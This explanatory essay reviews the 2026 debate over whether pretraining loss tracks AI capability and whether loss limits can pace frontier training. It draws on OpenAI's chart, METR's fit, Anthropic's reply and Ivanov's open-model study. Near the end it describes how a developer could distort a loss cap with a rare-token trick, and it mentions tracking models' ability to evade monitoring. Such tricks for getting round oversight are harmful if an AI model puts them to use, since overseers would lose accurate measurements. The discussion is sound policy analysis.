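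Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. That tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it usually needs fewer tokens for the same text. An uncorrected chart would make the models from GPT-4o onwards look slightly worse than they were. This might hide some progress after GPT-4, but it can't explain a steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

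Models with the same loss can differ in ability, even when the loss is measured on the same text and in the same units. Du and colleagues cite Tay and others, who found that models of different designs with the same pretraining loss performed differently after fine-tuning. They also cite Shin and others, who found that when the training text changes, lower perplexity doesn't always mean better few-shot results. A loss threshold therefore applies only to one family of models trained on similar data, and OpenAI's models since 2022 have probably changed too much to count as one family.

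### The change of slope in 2026

Two days after OpenAI published its pretraining losses, METR examined how fast they had fallen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the losses of 13 OpenAI models by release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

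The first line gives a misleading impression of steady progress. A fall of 0.022 a year adds up to between 0.07 and 0.09 over the three to four years it covers, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, though it was released almost three years later. OpenAI's pretraining improved once and then barely improved for several years, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5.

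Combining the second slope with Pachocki's forecast gives a date. Starting from 0.76, loss has to fall by 0.06 to reach the top of the forecast window and by 0.08 to reach the bottom:

0.06/0.156 = 0.38 years, or about 4.6 months

0.08/0.156 = 0.51 years, or about 6.2 months

Counting from the day OpenAI published the figures, that puts the date between mid-April and late May 2027. At the earlier slope, covering the same distance would take 2.7 to 3.6 years. The date therefore depends almost entirely on whether the steep decline continues, and the evidence for that decline covers only nine months.

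In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that the decline has an ordinary explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. It solved the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then also use computing power it had accumulated but not yet put into a larger pretraining run. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. If gw is right, the steep slope reflects a one-time catch-up, and the slope will flatten when the accumulated ideas and compute run out.

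The slope could instead stay steep or increase if AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist doubts the explanation some people give that coding agents caused a recent acceleration in the abilities of Anthropic's models. Improvement in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when agents were too weak to be the reason. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies may just have started using reinforcement learning on a large scale, Anthropic about a year after OpenAI. However, that argument concerns test scores, and reinforcement learning after pretraining can't change the loss that OpenAI plotted.

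The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Recent models train on more code than older ones, so their loss on code might fall quickly even if their general ability to predict text improved slowly. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and adds that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help to decide between these explanations. If OpenAI's newer models lie on the same curve of loss against compute as the older ones, the company just started using more compute, but if they lie below it, its methods or data have improved. Even without that chart, the break shows that loss is much less predictable by date than by compute. A forecaster who extended the old line in January 2026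 would have expected loss to fall by less than 0.02 by November, but on METR's second line it fell by about 0.12.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic replied on December 4 with a loss curve of its own. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026). He objects to using loss to set a limit on training, because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

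oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures behind this objection. They compare loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. For comparison, GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, released more than three years apart, differ by 36 points (126 and 162) on the original index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains. The gap is smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

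GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. However, it scores 10 points above GPT-4o, which has a higher loss and, like GPT-4.5, is not a reasoning model. Lower loss may well bring more ability when the later training is similar.

Pretraining loss no longer marks where new abilities appear once a model undergoes reinforcement learning, which optimises something else. The model writes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, and the algorithm makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 this way to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 90% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about 12% of the time. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 98% per step, the model will solve it about 67% of the time, and it may also learn to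 notice and correct its mistakes. The pretraining loss can't reflect these gains, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki, too, says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it. This is a plausible reason to expect some relation between pretraining loss and the highest ability that later training can reach. It also means that the loss at which an ability appears depends on how good the later training is. In Snell and colleagues' work, for example, fine-tuning on more examples moved the thresholds to a higher loss. An OpenAI model with a loss of 0.76 solved open problems after reinforcement learning with 2026 methods. The same pretrained model might have solved none of them with 2023 methods, and a model with a loss of 0.80 might solve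 some with methods better than those of 2026.

Twice in OpenAI's history, loss or measured ability has started improving faster without the other doing so. In 2024 its loss hardly changed, while its models' progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed, according to nostalgebraist. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. In 2026 OpenAI's loss began falling seven times as fast, without a matching acceleration on Epoch AI's index. The best score on the index rose from 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year, close to the existing trend of 16.6.

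Three METR researchers suggested on December 5 that the second mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas most tests let it write a long answer. A model might become much better at predicting tokens without improving as much at using a long answer to think. METR presents this only as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

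The index may also be too crude to show the change. Each of the two scores above is uncertain by about three points or more, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower than 15 points a year. And because capability scores have no natural unit, a point near the top of the scale may represent a larger gain in ability than one near the bottom.

### Nineteen open models

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data. Researchers can avoid this problem by using open models, which anyone can run on the same text.

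Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did this in November 2026 with 19 open reasoning models. They had from 8 billion to a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each pretrained model's loss on text from after all the models' training data ended, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a straight-line formula of this form:

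ECI = a − b × loss + c × release date

ECI is Epoch AI's index, and the date refers to the finished reasoning model. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in the index. The constant c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0, so a model that comes out a year after another with the same pretraining loss will typically score about seven points higher.

The best open models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period. About half of that gain (6.9 points, or 52%) would have happened without any fall in loss, and the rest came with better pretraining.

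The study is also relevant to Ord's worry about code. Ivanov measured loss on three mixtures, one of web text, one of code and one of miscellaneous material, and the main result hardly depended on which he used, though losses on individual datasets didn't always agree so closely. The agreement between mixtures suggests that a loss measured on code can substitute for a broader one when comparing open models. It is weaker evidence about the break in OpenAI's curve, because OpenAI may have changed the share of code in its training data more than the developers of the open models did.

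Ivanov's formula accounts for 90% of the variation in average performance across many tests. That average can rise smoothly while performance on single tasks jumps, and ordinary loss has the same limitation. The sample also covers a huge range of sizes, and almost any measure of scale will separate a model with 8 billion parameters from one with a trillion. Ivanov fitted the formula to all 19 models at once, and so did not test whether it predicts later models.

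The rate of 6.9 points a year may not hold for other models either. All 19 models were reasoning models, so the data don't cover the step from ordinary to reasoning models. When OpenAI took that step, from GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points in about a year with no real change in loss. Someone using Ivanov's rate to forecast that year would have expected about a third of the gain. Ivanov says it is uncertain whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

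### Proposals to limit training by loss

Pachocki published the losses to propose using loss to help set limits on training. In Kaplan's summary, each developer would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to train a model past a limit until the developer's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, and Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for such limits.

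A developer can forecast loss before a training run and measure it throughout, which makes it practical to stop the run before it crosses a loss limit. Loss also falls when training methods improve, and a limit on compute would not account for those improvements. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers loss to compute because more efficient use of compute seems to account for much of the recent acceleration.

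Under the proposal, developers should be better prepared before they train a model below each loss limit, but they don't need to know which abilities will appear there. Somebody still has to choose the limits, and a limit at 0.70 protects against an ability that appears at 0.69 but not one that appears at 0.72. Setting limits close together would reduce this risk, provided that little changes between one limit and the next. Du and colleagues' results offer some support for that assumption, because scores on the four late tests began to rise at a definite loss but then climbed gradually. It is unknown whether dangerous abilities behave in the same way.

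The proposal also assumes that models with the same loss will continue to have roughly the same abilities, but the evidence is against this. Ivanov calculates that if the results for open models carry over, a fixed cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, with a 95% range from 35% to 75% of the current speed. That slowdown might still be worthwhile. However, the estimate assumes that reinforcement learning and other later training would keep improving at the same rate under a cap. Developers would have a strong incentive to move researchers and computing power to later training, so the slowdown could be smaller.

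oaoage lists this shift as one of Kaplan's three drawbacks, and Kaplan thinks that it could make development more dangerous. His others are that loss doesn't register the gains from reinforcement learning and that developers could change the number through the design of the training or the format of the evaluation.

Ivanov gives an extreme example of such manipulation. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, but it could be arbitrarily capable. A developer could easily build a subtler version by making the model give one rare token a probability of e^(−50). Each appearance of the token would then add about 50 to the total loss, so if it makes up 0.1% of the test text, the average loss would rise by about 0.05. A model's measured loss would go from 0.70 to 0.75, but the model would be almost as useful as before. An inspector with access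 to the model could catch this trick by looking at the loss on each token, but might not notice a less obvious one.

Kaplan proposes instead to track several quantities, which oaoage lists as a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, and they reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. But a developer can measure them only in a model it has already trained, so a limit based on them would take effect after the ability had appeared. To stop earlier, the developer would have to forecast them from weaker models.
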